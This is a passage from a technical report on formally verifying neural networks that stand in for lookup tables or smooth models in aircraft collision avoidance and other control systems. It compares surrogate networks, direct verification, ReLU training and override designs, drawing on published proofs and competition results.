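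The remaining disagreements did not make the system worse overall. In millions of simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency and slightly worse on one operational measure. Julian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the network's continuous output, which smooths over artefacts of the grid. A surrogate can therefore be better than the original because of their differences, which is a reason to base requirements on the task rather than on fidelity to the original.

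Julian and colleagues wanted a neural network because it was small, and they chose ReLU because it makes deep networks easier to train. Verification played no part in the choice of ReLU.

### What Reluplex proved

A later version split the single network into 45, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each has five inputs, six hidden layers with 300 ReLU nodes in total, and five outputs. Each network has about 13,300 weights and biases, and all 45 together take up less than 3 MB.

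Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of these prototype networks. Some properties applied to most of the 45 networks and others to only one, so there were 171 checks:

| property | proved | false | timed out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| if the intruder is distant and much slower, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| in similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 1 | 35 | 0 |
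| if the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| six properties of single networks | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The first row took about four and a half days of computing. The team later judged the 35 failures in the second row acceptable because the fault was in the property rather than the networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so if the aircraft is already turning, "clear of conflict" can score worst even when the intruder is far away.

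The failure in the last row was a real defect. When the aircraft are well separated in altitude and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, the network should either continue that turn or give the all-clear. Reluplex found an input for which it did neither and disagreed with the lookup table. The team had already seen this discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network.

"Proved" needs a qualification here because Reluplex itself rounds its calculations. It measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues say this increases confidence but doesn't guarantee soundness.

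### Averaging can undo a proved property

The proofs concern one network and one exact input, but ACAS X never has the exact state of an encounter. Its sensors give a weighted set of possible states. The system averages each advisory's cost over those states, then picks the advisory with the lowest average.

A property that holds in every possible state can fail after this averaging. Suppose the intruder is almost directly ahead, and the sensors can't tell whether it is slightly to the left or slightly to the right. The costs might be:

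| possible state | turn left | clear of conflict | turn right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| intruder slightly left | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| intruder slightly right | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| average | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The network satisfies the property in the third row of the Reluplex results because "clear of conflict" isn't the best advisory in either state. But that advisory still has the lowest average cost, so the system would advise the aircraft to carry on. The real networks may never produce costs like these, though the proofs don't rule them out.

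A bound on a score still holds after averaging. If the "clear of conflict" score is below a threshold in every possible state, so is its average. A team that plans to average outputs should therefore prove bounds on the scores, or on the differences between them, instead of proving which advisory has the best score. For example, it could prove that a given turn always has a lower, and therefore better, score than "clear of conflict". ACAS X also adds penalties after averaging, such as one that discourages descents near the ground, and the proof has to account for those too.

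Repeated use adds another difficulty because each advisory changes the next input. These prototype networks produced Bak and Tran's near-collisions, described earlier, even though they satisfied the standard property for an intruder directly ahead. *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* extends single-network checks into benchmarks for this whole feedback loop.

The tables can be flawed too. A formal analysis of an ACAS X table found regions where its advice was provably safe, but also situations where following it could lead to a near-collision. A network that copied that table perfectly would have the same faults.

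### Does the standard system use tables or networks?

The best available evidence suggests that ACAS X uses lookup tables rather than neural networks. Katz, Moss and colleagues, including researchers from MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Stanford who helped develop ACAS X, say that manufacturers use a lookup table supplied to them, and that updating the logic means uploading a new table. They mention neural networks only to say that recent work has "explored" using them to compress the table further.

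The International Federation of Airworthiness, however, says that onboard versions of ACAS X are "compressed using deep neural networks", in a passage about ACAS Xa, the version for airliners. This is probably a mistake. The developers' review is a more direct source, and Julian and colleagues report that a simpler method, which stores repeated blocks of values only once, had already made the ACAS Xa tables small enough. The large tables that prompted the work on networks belong to ACAS Xu.

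RTCA, an American body that writes standards for aircraft equipment, put approval of the ACAS Xu equipment standard on the agenda for a meeting on 9 September 2020 (RTCA, 2021). *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, from Airbus, ONERA and elsewhere, treats the tables as part of that standard. But a standard describes what equipment must do, so it doesn't show that anyone has installed such equipment.

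ACAS Xu flew on NASA's Ikhana aircraft in 2014, but that doesn't show that anyone has shipped a network, because researchers first published the idea of replacing its table with a network two years later. MathWorks' more recent *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* is a software vendor's worked example, despite the word "Deploy" in its title. It verifies the 45 networks and then tests them in a simulated aircraft.

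### A network that falls back on the table

The Airbus and ONERA proposal comes closest to a design that a regulator might accept. It uses the network in most situations and a small part of the table in the rest. The table is the requirement, so the aim is to show that the combined system gives the same advice as the table.

The design works in three steps. Engineers first train ReLU networks on the table, using every entry, because in this unusual case they want the network to memorise its training data. They then divide the input space into boxes whose corners are points in the table. For each box $B$, a verifier checks that

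$$\text{advisories}_N(B) \subseteq \text{advisories}_T(B)$$

where the left side is every advisory that the network can give inside the box, and the right side is every advisory that the table can give there. Finally, they store a list of the boxes that fail the check. In flight, a small program finds out whether the current state is in a listed box, and uses the stored part of the table if it is.

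This proves fidelity, but the proof is much easier than comparing $g$ with a smooth $f$. Inside each box, the table gives a short list of advisories, so the verifier only has to analyse one ReLU network.

The demonstration fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second and assumed no vertical separation, which left 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly, a fast but incomplete verifier, checked them in about 15 minutes. Exact solvers then spent 48 to 63 hours on the boxes DeepPoly couldn't decide. For the prototype networks that Reluplex had checked, the list of failed boxes was 974 kB, or about 40,000 boxes at 24 bytes each. For the newly trained networks, it was about 4 kB, or about 170 boxes.

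The result is encouraging because the fallback is tiny. The guarantee is also easy to explain, since the system uses the network only where its advice has been proved acceptable. But the paper's claim that the outputs exactly match the table's is a little too strong. If a box's corners carry two different advisories, the network may give either one anywhere in the box. In the 87% of boxes where the table has only one advisory, a successful check does mean exact agreement.

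The fixed speeds are a larger limitation. If both speeds could vary, the space would contain about 37 billion boxes, roughly 120,000 times as many. Checking them at the demonstration's pace would take one machine more than 600 years, although the work could easily be split among many machines. The paper argues that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case and that slower aircraft get similar advice. That claim needs its own proof, particularly since Bak and Tran found a collision at a speed just outside the range they had proved safe.

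### Estimating braking distance

Networks could also replace something larger or slower outside collision avoidance. In *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, Urban considers networks that use less computing power and time to estimate the distance an aircraft needs to stop. A warning system could compare the estimate with the runway length and tell the crew to land or go around.

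Urban illustrates the verification with a toy network of 12 ReLU nodes. Its six inputs are the aircraft's weight and speed, the temperature, altitude and wind, and the runway's slope. The property to verify is that the network always chooses "landing" over "go around" when every input is between −1 and 1, for a runway of length 2,500. This holds if the score for "landing" is always higher than the score for "go around".

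The simplest analysis tracks a separate range for each node. It finds that the difference lies between about −6,171 and 5,000 and raises an alarm, which may be false because separate ranges ignore the inputs that nodes share. For the difference to reach −6,171, two nodes in the last hidden layer would both have to take their largest values. But one node in the previous layer feeds the first with a weight of 2.3 and the second with a weight of −2.5, so a change in that node that raises one tends to lower the other. Urban goes on to more precise methods.

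This network would pass the stand-in test, but the published example is an illustration of verification methods, not aircraft equipment.

### Verified networks that replace nothing

Some verified industrial networks aren't surrogates. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues verified two networks that Boeing developed for a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Boeing trained both on data rather than to imitate another network.

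The first network has about 100,000 neurons and classifies objects in an aircraft's path as people, vehicles or something new. The property was that no small change to an image alters its label, and Kouvaros and colleagues tried it on 20 correctly classified images with two hours for each:

| largest change to any pixel | robust | not robust | timed out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
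| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the changes in the first two rows are smaller than one step of brightness in an ordinary image file, so these proofs give little assurance about rain or glare. The network was also wrong about 30% of the time overall. A robustness proof can hold whether the label is right or wrong, so it can't replace an accuracy test.

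The second network predicts whether a landing aircraft will collide with a vehicle on the ground. It has two hidden layers of 128 ReLU nodes, and the system rejects the landing if the predicted probability exceeds 0.75. Kouvaros and colleagues took 50 safe and 50 dangerous situations from a simulator and checked whether changing the inputs could change the decision. With the largest changes they tried, the decision was robust in all 50 safe situations and 45 of the dangerous ones. Each check took less than a second.

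This network ends in a sigmoid, which their verifier can't handle, but they didn't need a surrogate. Because the sigmoid always rises, its output exceeds 0.75 exactly when its input exceeds

$$\ln\frac{0.75}{1 - 0.75} \approx 1.099$$

So they checked that condition on the sigmoid's input and left the sigmoid out of the proof. The same method works for any network whose only smooth activation is an increasing function at the output, as long as the property sets fixed limits on the output. The original network can then run unchanged.

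*Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen without this step. The project aimed to build a verified network for JetBot, a small robot kit with a camera, that would find the centre of a Lego road. The network has 234,136 parameters and uses ReLU, except for a tanh at the output. The property to be verified was that a slight change to an image moves the predicted centre only slightly.

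They didn't get a proof. Two verifiers rejected the network as unsupported, a third stopped with an error and a fourth returned "unknown". Another tool did compute bounds, but for changes of 0.001 to a sample image 112 pixels wide, the bounds only placed the centre between pixels 9 and 107 horizontally. For changes of 0.01, the range covered the whole image.

Complete verification of Bukhari and colleagues' network was possible in principle. Its max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several neighbouring values, are piecewise linear, and its tanh could have been inverted in the same way as Boeing's sigmoid, because the property compares the output with one fixed prediction. They blame tanh and max-pooling for much of the trouble, but the practical obstacles were the network's size and tools built for simpler layers.

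### How the cases score

The table also includes the 161-neuron steering network that Shriver and colleagues trained to imitate a larger one:

| case | piecewise linear? | stands in for | proof about that network | status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu networks | yes | tables | 130 of 171 checks proved | prototype |
| Airbus and ONERA hybrid | yes | tables | agrees with the table at fixed speeds, apart from listed boxes | research |
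| braking-distance example | yes | a slower calculation | simplest analysis raised an alarm | illustration |
| Shriver and colleagues' steering network | yes | a larger network | all 10 properties proved | research |
| Boeing object classifier | except the last step | nothing | 20 of 20 for the smallest changes, none for the largest | research |
| Boeing landing network | except the last step | nothing | 95 of 100 for the largest changes | research |
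| JetBot network | except the last step | nothing | none | robot kit |

The ACAS Xu, hybrid and steering networks each meet every criterion except being in service. ACAS X is an accepted international standard, but it uses a lookup table rather than a neural network.

This result applies to aviation. A car maker or medical-device company can sell a product without publishing its networks or any proofs about them, so a lack of published cases in those industries would be weak evidence that none exist. Research has reached other fields, as the spacecraft, prosthetic-leg and power-grid networks mentioned earlier show, but the surrogates for the last two were used to bound the smooth originals, not to replace them.

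Piecewise-linear activations are adopted more readily when no proof is needed. The designers of MobileNetV3, the phone network described earlier, justified their substitutions with measurements of speed and accuracy, as did Mirzadeh and colleagues when they put ReLU into language models. Neither kind of network is piecewise linear as a whole, so neither would pass the first test.

### What practitioners say is missing

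Engineers who work on these systems give several reasons why verified networks haven't replaced tables in aircraft. *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues) says that a compressed network can't be certified for aircraft unless someone exhaustively verifies that it is safe. The Reluplex results are impressive but fall short of exhaustive verification. According to the Airbus and ONERA paper, the ten properties have no explicit link to the ACAS Xu standard and wouldn't be enough to certify the system.

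Certification rules are another obstacle, since ED-324 is still unfinished. The same paper's argument for certifying the hybrid has 120 elements, and the proof about the network is only one part of it. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, likewise describes machine learning in safety-critical aircraft systems as still having conditions to meet.

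Kouvaros and colleagues consider scale the biggest challenge, because industrial networks can have hundreds of thousands or millions of parameters, and analysing a whole system is harder still. Scale explains the timeouts on Boeing's image classifier, but it explains less about ACAS Xu, whose networks are so small that Reluplex settled 166 of its 171 checks in 2017. For ACAS Xu, the harder problems are deciding which properties would make the aircraft safe and proving them for the whole system. Regulators have also already accepted the table, an advantage that no proof gives a network.

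There is still a reason to want a smaller system. According to the Airbus and ONERA paper, the ACAS Xu tables take up 4 GB, and little memory of that size on the market meets aviation's constraints. Work on the networks continues in France, where an ONERA workshop programme lists one talk on implementing ACAS Xu exactly under the draft standard and another on formally verifying an embedded network for it.

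## When is another course better than running the surrogate?

A team that wants a guarantee for a smooth network has four alternatives to running $g$. It can verify $f$ directly, train a ReLU network instead so that no smooth original exists, keep running $f$ after proving a stricter property of $g$, or let a small verified component overrule $f$ when necessary. These options differ in how strong the guarantee is, how much accuracy the product keeps, how large a network they can handle and how much work they add at deployment.

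### Verifying $f$ as it is

A verifier can leave a smooth curve in the network and enclose it between two straight lines. A network with one input and two tanh neurons shows how this leads to a proof:

$$y = \tanh(2x) - \tanh(x), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1.5$$

Suppose $y$ must never exceed 0.35. Its true maximum is about 0.300, so the property holds, but a verifier still has to prove it. Bounding each neuron separately ignores that the neurons share an input, as in the earlier interval example, and shows only that $y$ is at most 0.995.

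Lines give a better answer because they keep track of $x$. On this range tanh bends downwards, so a tangent lies above the curve, and a line joining two of its points lies below the curve between them. With a suitable tangent to $\tanh(2x)$ and the line that joins the ends of $\tanh(x)$,

$$y \;\le\; (0.472 + 0.603x) - 0.603x \;=\; 0.472$$

This is still too high, so the verifier splits the range at 0.75 and draws new lines for each half. Shorter pieces of a curve are straighter, so the lines fit them more closely:

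| range of $x$ | upper bound on $y$ |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 1.5 | 0.472 |
| 0 to 0.75 | 0.338 |
| 0.75 to 1.5 | 0.270 |

Both halves stay below 0.35, which proves the property for $f$ itself.

The lines that fit the curve most closely aren't always the best ones. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a small sigmoid network that should score one class highest throughout a region. With the lines that enclose the least area, the computed bounds on that class's lead are −0.079 and 6.073, so the proof fails. Tangents at the two ends of the range look much looser, but they guarantee a lead of at least 0.177, and the proof succeeds.

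An image network can have thousands of inputs, and splitting all their ranges would create far too many cases. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GenBaB, which instead splits the range of values entering one neuron at a time. It discards each case it can prove and splits the others again, until none is left or time runs out.

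A smooth curve has no obvious splitting point like the corner at zero in a ReLU. GenBaB therefore calculates good splitting points in advance, by minimising the area between the lines on both sides of the split, and stores them in a table. For simple activation functions, this calculation took one or two minutes per network. To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB quickly estimates how much each possible split would improve the final bound.

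Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on classifiers of small colour photographs. The property was that changing every colour value by up to 1/255 never alters the label. They left out images that a simpler method could already prove or that an attack could fool, and allowed five minutes for each of the rest. The table gives the number proved out of 100:

| network | lines only | with splitting |
| --- | --- | --- |
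| sigmoid, 4 layers of 100 | 28 | 58 |
| sigmoid, 4 layers of 500 | 16 | 24 |
| tanh, 4 layers of 100 | 25 | 49 |
| tanh, 6 layers of 100 | 6 | 10 |
| GELU, 4 layers of 100 | 44 | 82 |
| GELU, 4 layers of 500 | 27 | 39 |

Splitting nearly doubled the number of proofs on the smallest networks, but most images remained unresolved on the larger ones. On the smallest GELU network, always splitting ranges in the middle produced 64 proofs. A better choice of neuron raised this to 74, and better splitting points raised it to 82.

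### Results from the 2026 competition

GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition. Ladner and colleagues report its results on several benchmarks that contain smooth functions:

| benchmark | smooth parts | parameters | settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| distorted handwritten digits | sigmoid | 342,000–855,000 | 72 of 72 |
| databases and video streaming | sigmoid | 33,000–37 million | 194 of 194 |
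| power-grid planning | sigmoid, sine, products | 4,000–680,000 | 68 of 69 |
| vision transformers | softmax, products | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |

The power-grid networks use only ReLU. The smooth functions come from the equations used to check whether the network's plan obeys the physics of the grid. A deliberately simple tool that draws lines but never splits proved only 17 of those 69, so most of the proofs depend on splitting and other refinements. None of the benchmark descriptions mentions tanh or GELU, so the tests by Shi and colleagues remain better evidence for those functions.

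Another tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries, but this is weak evidence that it is better. The benchmark's designers had removed most images on which an attack could fool the network, so a tool that answered "safe" every time, even wrongly, could also get a perfect score. On the distorted digits, ACT lost points on seven queries for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Shi and colleagues found a similar problem in earlier work, which reported proofs for 96 of 100 images on a sigmoid network even though an attack succeeded on eight of them.

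### What direct verification gives up

Enclosing curves between lines is sound but not complete. In the two-neuron example, a limit of 0.301 leaves a margin of only 0.0007. The verifier can still prove that the limit holds, but near the peak it must split $x$ into slices no wider than about 0.09. If the limit equals the exact maximum, the splitting never ends, whereas a complete verifier could prove the equivalent property of a piecewise-linear $g$.

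Timeouts are the bigger loss in practice, since rounding can break a property with no margin anyway. A timeout leaves the team with neither a proof nor a counterexample, as happened with 77 of the 200 vision-transformer queries.

Another compromise is to use a delta-complete solver, which reports either that no counterexample exists or that one may exist if the constraints are loosened by $\delta$, a small tolerance the user chooses. Suppose the property is that $\tanh(x)$ never exceeds 0.906 for inputs up to 1.5, where its largest value is about 0.9051. With $\delta = 0.001$, the solver may report a possible counterexample, because tanh exceeds the loosened bound of 0.905. With $\delta = 0.0001$, the loosened bound is 0.9059, so the solver has to report that none exists.

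*Generate and Verify* (2020) applied dReal, a solver of this kind, to image networks. dReal can handle tanh, sigmoid and softmax exactly as they are defined. If the answer is inconclusive, the user can try a smaller $\delta$, but this may never settle the question. The paper names scalability as the main obstacle to using such tools widely.

*LinSyn* (2022) uses dReal only to check that a proposed line lies above an activation function. The line has to be raised by $\delta$ to pass the check, but with $\delta = 10^{-7}$ this hardly loosens the bound. A faster method then uses the line to verify the whole network.

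### Training with ReLU from the start

A network trained with ReLU can have the same kind of guarantee as $g$, because complete verification applies to it directly. It is also easier to verify, because it doesn't need several ReLUs to approximate each curve. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 queries about the ACAS Xu networks within 116 seconds each, whereas Reluplex had left a few unsettled.

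Verifiers can also prove some properties of much larger ReLU networks. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some concerned changes to a single pixel.

Training can also make a network easier to verify. Certified training penalises a network if the computed bounds on its outputs allow a wrong answer, even if no wrong answer has appeared. Ladner and colleagues give results for image classifiers trained this way, using a standard seven-layer design that normally uses ReLU. "Proved" means that the network labelled the image correctly and α,β-CROWN proved that no permitted change would alter the label. It had up to 1,000 seconds per image:

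| network | largest change | accuracy | proved | timed out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| standard | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| wider | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| standard | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

A verifier that is complete in theory can therefore also fail to produce a result in practice. The timeouts leave it unclear which of the first two networks is more robust. If every unresolved case were robust, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%.

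Small networks seem to lose little accuracy by using ReLU, as the earlier comparisons showed, so training with ReLU is usually the best course for a new controller. This isn't possible if the team can't retrain, for example because a supplier delivered $f$ without its training data.

### Keeping $f$ and allowing for the difference

This course works like the margin for rounding, with a bound $D$ on the difference between $f$ and $g$ in place of $E$, so the verifier has to prove that $g$ never exceeds $L - D$. The product doesn't change, so it keeps all its accuracy, but someone has to prove the bound $D$, which may be larger than the margin. One of the competition's benchmarks covers a closely related step for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. Each query tests whether the controller's output stays within a fixed band around a linear formula. α,β-CROWN settled all 60 queries and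 found that the output stayed within the band in 59. Wherever the check succeeded, an analysis of the whole aircraft can then use the formula and band instead of the controller.

### Letting a small component overrule $f$

In an override design, $f$ suggests an action, and a small program decides whether to carry it out or use a safe backup action instead. The proof is about the switch and the backup, so $f$ can be any size and nobody has to verify it. The team chooses a set $V$ of acceptable states and proves three things:

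1. Every state in $V$ is safe.
2. From every state in $V$, the backup action leads to another state in $V$.
3. The switch accepts an action from $f$ only if that action also leads to a state in $V$.

If the system starts in $V$, it then stays there whatever $f$ suggests.

For example, a vehicle driving towards a wall might choose an action every 0.1 seconds and be able to brake at 5 m/s². At speed $v$ it needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop, so $V$ contains every state with at least that much room. At 10 m/s it needs 10 metres, so if it is 10.5 metres from the wall, its state is in $V$, and a switch that checks only the current state would let $f$ accelerate at 2 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the vehicle would be 9.49 metres from the wall at 10.2 m/s and need 10.40 metres to stop, so a collision would be unavoidable. The switch therefore has to check the next state and allow for sensor errors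 and delays.

For more complicated systems, a network can learn the set $V$. The competition includes small ReLU networks that do this for control tasks with two to six state variables, using 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Each query tests, over the whole permitted state space, whether the learned set excludes unsafe states and whether the system stays inside it. Of the 12 queries, six were true and six were false, so a learned $V$ needs its own proof before a product relies on it.

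Condition 2 also depends on a model of the physical system. Another competition benchmark, for a small drone's controller, replaces the drone's equations of motion with a ReLU network, which makes verification easier. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 queries, but the proofs apply to the approximate equations. A team can close the transfer gap for a controller by running $g$, but it can't make a real drone move exactly as the ReLU network predicts.

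A verified component can also filter what goes into a larger model. The competition's safeNLP networks each have 128 hidden ReLU nodes and classify sentences, for example to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. The verifier α,β-CROWN checked 1,080 regions, each around reworded versions of a sentence. It proved that every point in 418 of them was classified correctly and found a counterexample in each of the other 662. The filter receives 30 numbers that a separate language model has calculated from the text, so some counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, and the proofs don't cover the language model.

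An override design keeps the accuracy of $f$ as long as it rarely switches to the backup. The backup must always be available, which is easier to arrange for a vehicle that can stop than for an aircraft in flight. The Airbus and ONERA hybrid described earlier uses the original lookup table as its backup.

### Choosing a course

| course | guarantee | accuracy | size | work at deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
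| run $g$ | exact for $g$ | depends on the segments | small | replace $f$ and test again |
| verify $f$ | sound for $f$, but may time out | unchanged | small to medium | almost none |
| train with ReLU | exact for the network | depends on the task | largest for complete verification | none beyond a normal release |
| keep $f$, prove more about $g$ | sound for $f$, with less margin | unchanged | small | almost none |
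| overrule $f$ | only what the switch protects | unchanged until the switch intervenes | any size for $f$ | build and run a switch and a backup |

(Rounding affects every row, and each proof needs some margin for it.)

The best argument for running $g$ is that its arithmetic is simple and a complete verifier can find its worst output exactly, so the team knows how much rounding error it can tolerate. The lines in the two-neuron example proved only that the output never exceeds 0.338, although its true maximum was 0.300. The program that runs $g$ also needs no library function for tanh. But a network trained with ReLU has the same advantages and fewer nodes to verify, so the case for $g$ depends on having an $f$ that is worth keeping and can't easily be retrained.

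The best argument against $g$ is that direct verifiers keep improving, so a team is less likely to need a surrogate. Shi and colleagues described GenBaB as the first method to support the power-grid problem, and two years later eight tools in the competition could settle at least some of that problem's queries. The overall runner-up, Vibecheck, was built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, against 3,164 for α,β-CROWN. But better verifiers will also speed up proofs about $g$. Shi and colleagues didn't test surrogates, so their results don't show which approach would be faster for the same network.

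For a small controller on fixed hardware, a team that can still choose the activation function should choose ReLU. A team that already has a smooth $f$ should first try to verify it directly, because that leaves the product unchanged. Running $g$ makes sense if direct verification times out, if the chip can't compute tanh dependably, or if the chip already computes tanh from a table of straight segments, like the hardware unit that Reggiani and colleagues designed. In the last case the product runs a piecewise-linear network anyway, and the verifier should analyse the segments in that table.

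A large perception network is a poor candidate for a surrogate, because the extra segments make an already difficult proof harder. A ReLU network may still allow proofs about small changes to particular images. If the requirement concerns the behaviour of a whole vehicle, an override is more promising, provided the switch can rely on something other than the camera network, such as a distance sensor.

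If other software uses the network's gradients, the team should normally keep the original network $f$ and verify it directly, because straight segments reproduce slopes poorly. The team could still use a coarse surrogate $g$ as the backup controller in an override design, because that design uses only the output of $g$, not its gradients.
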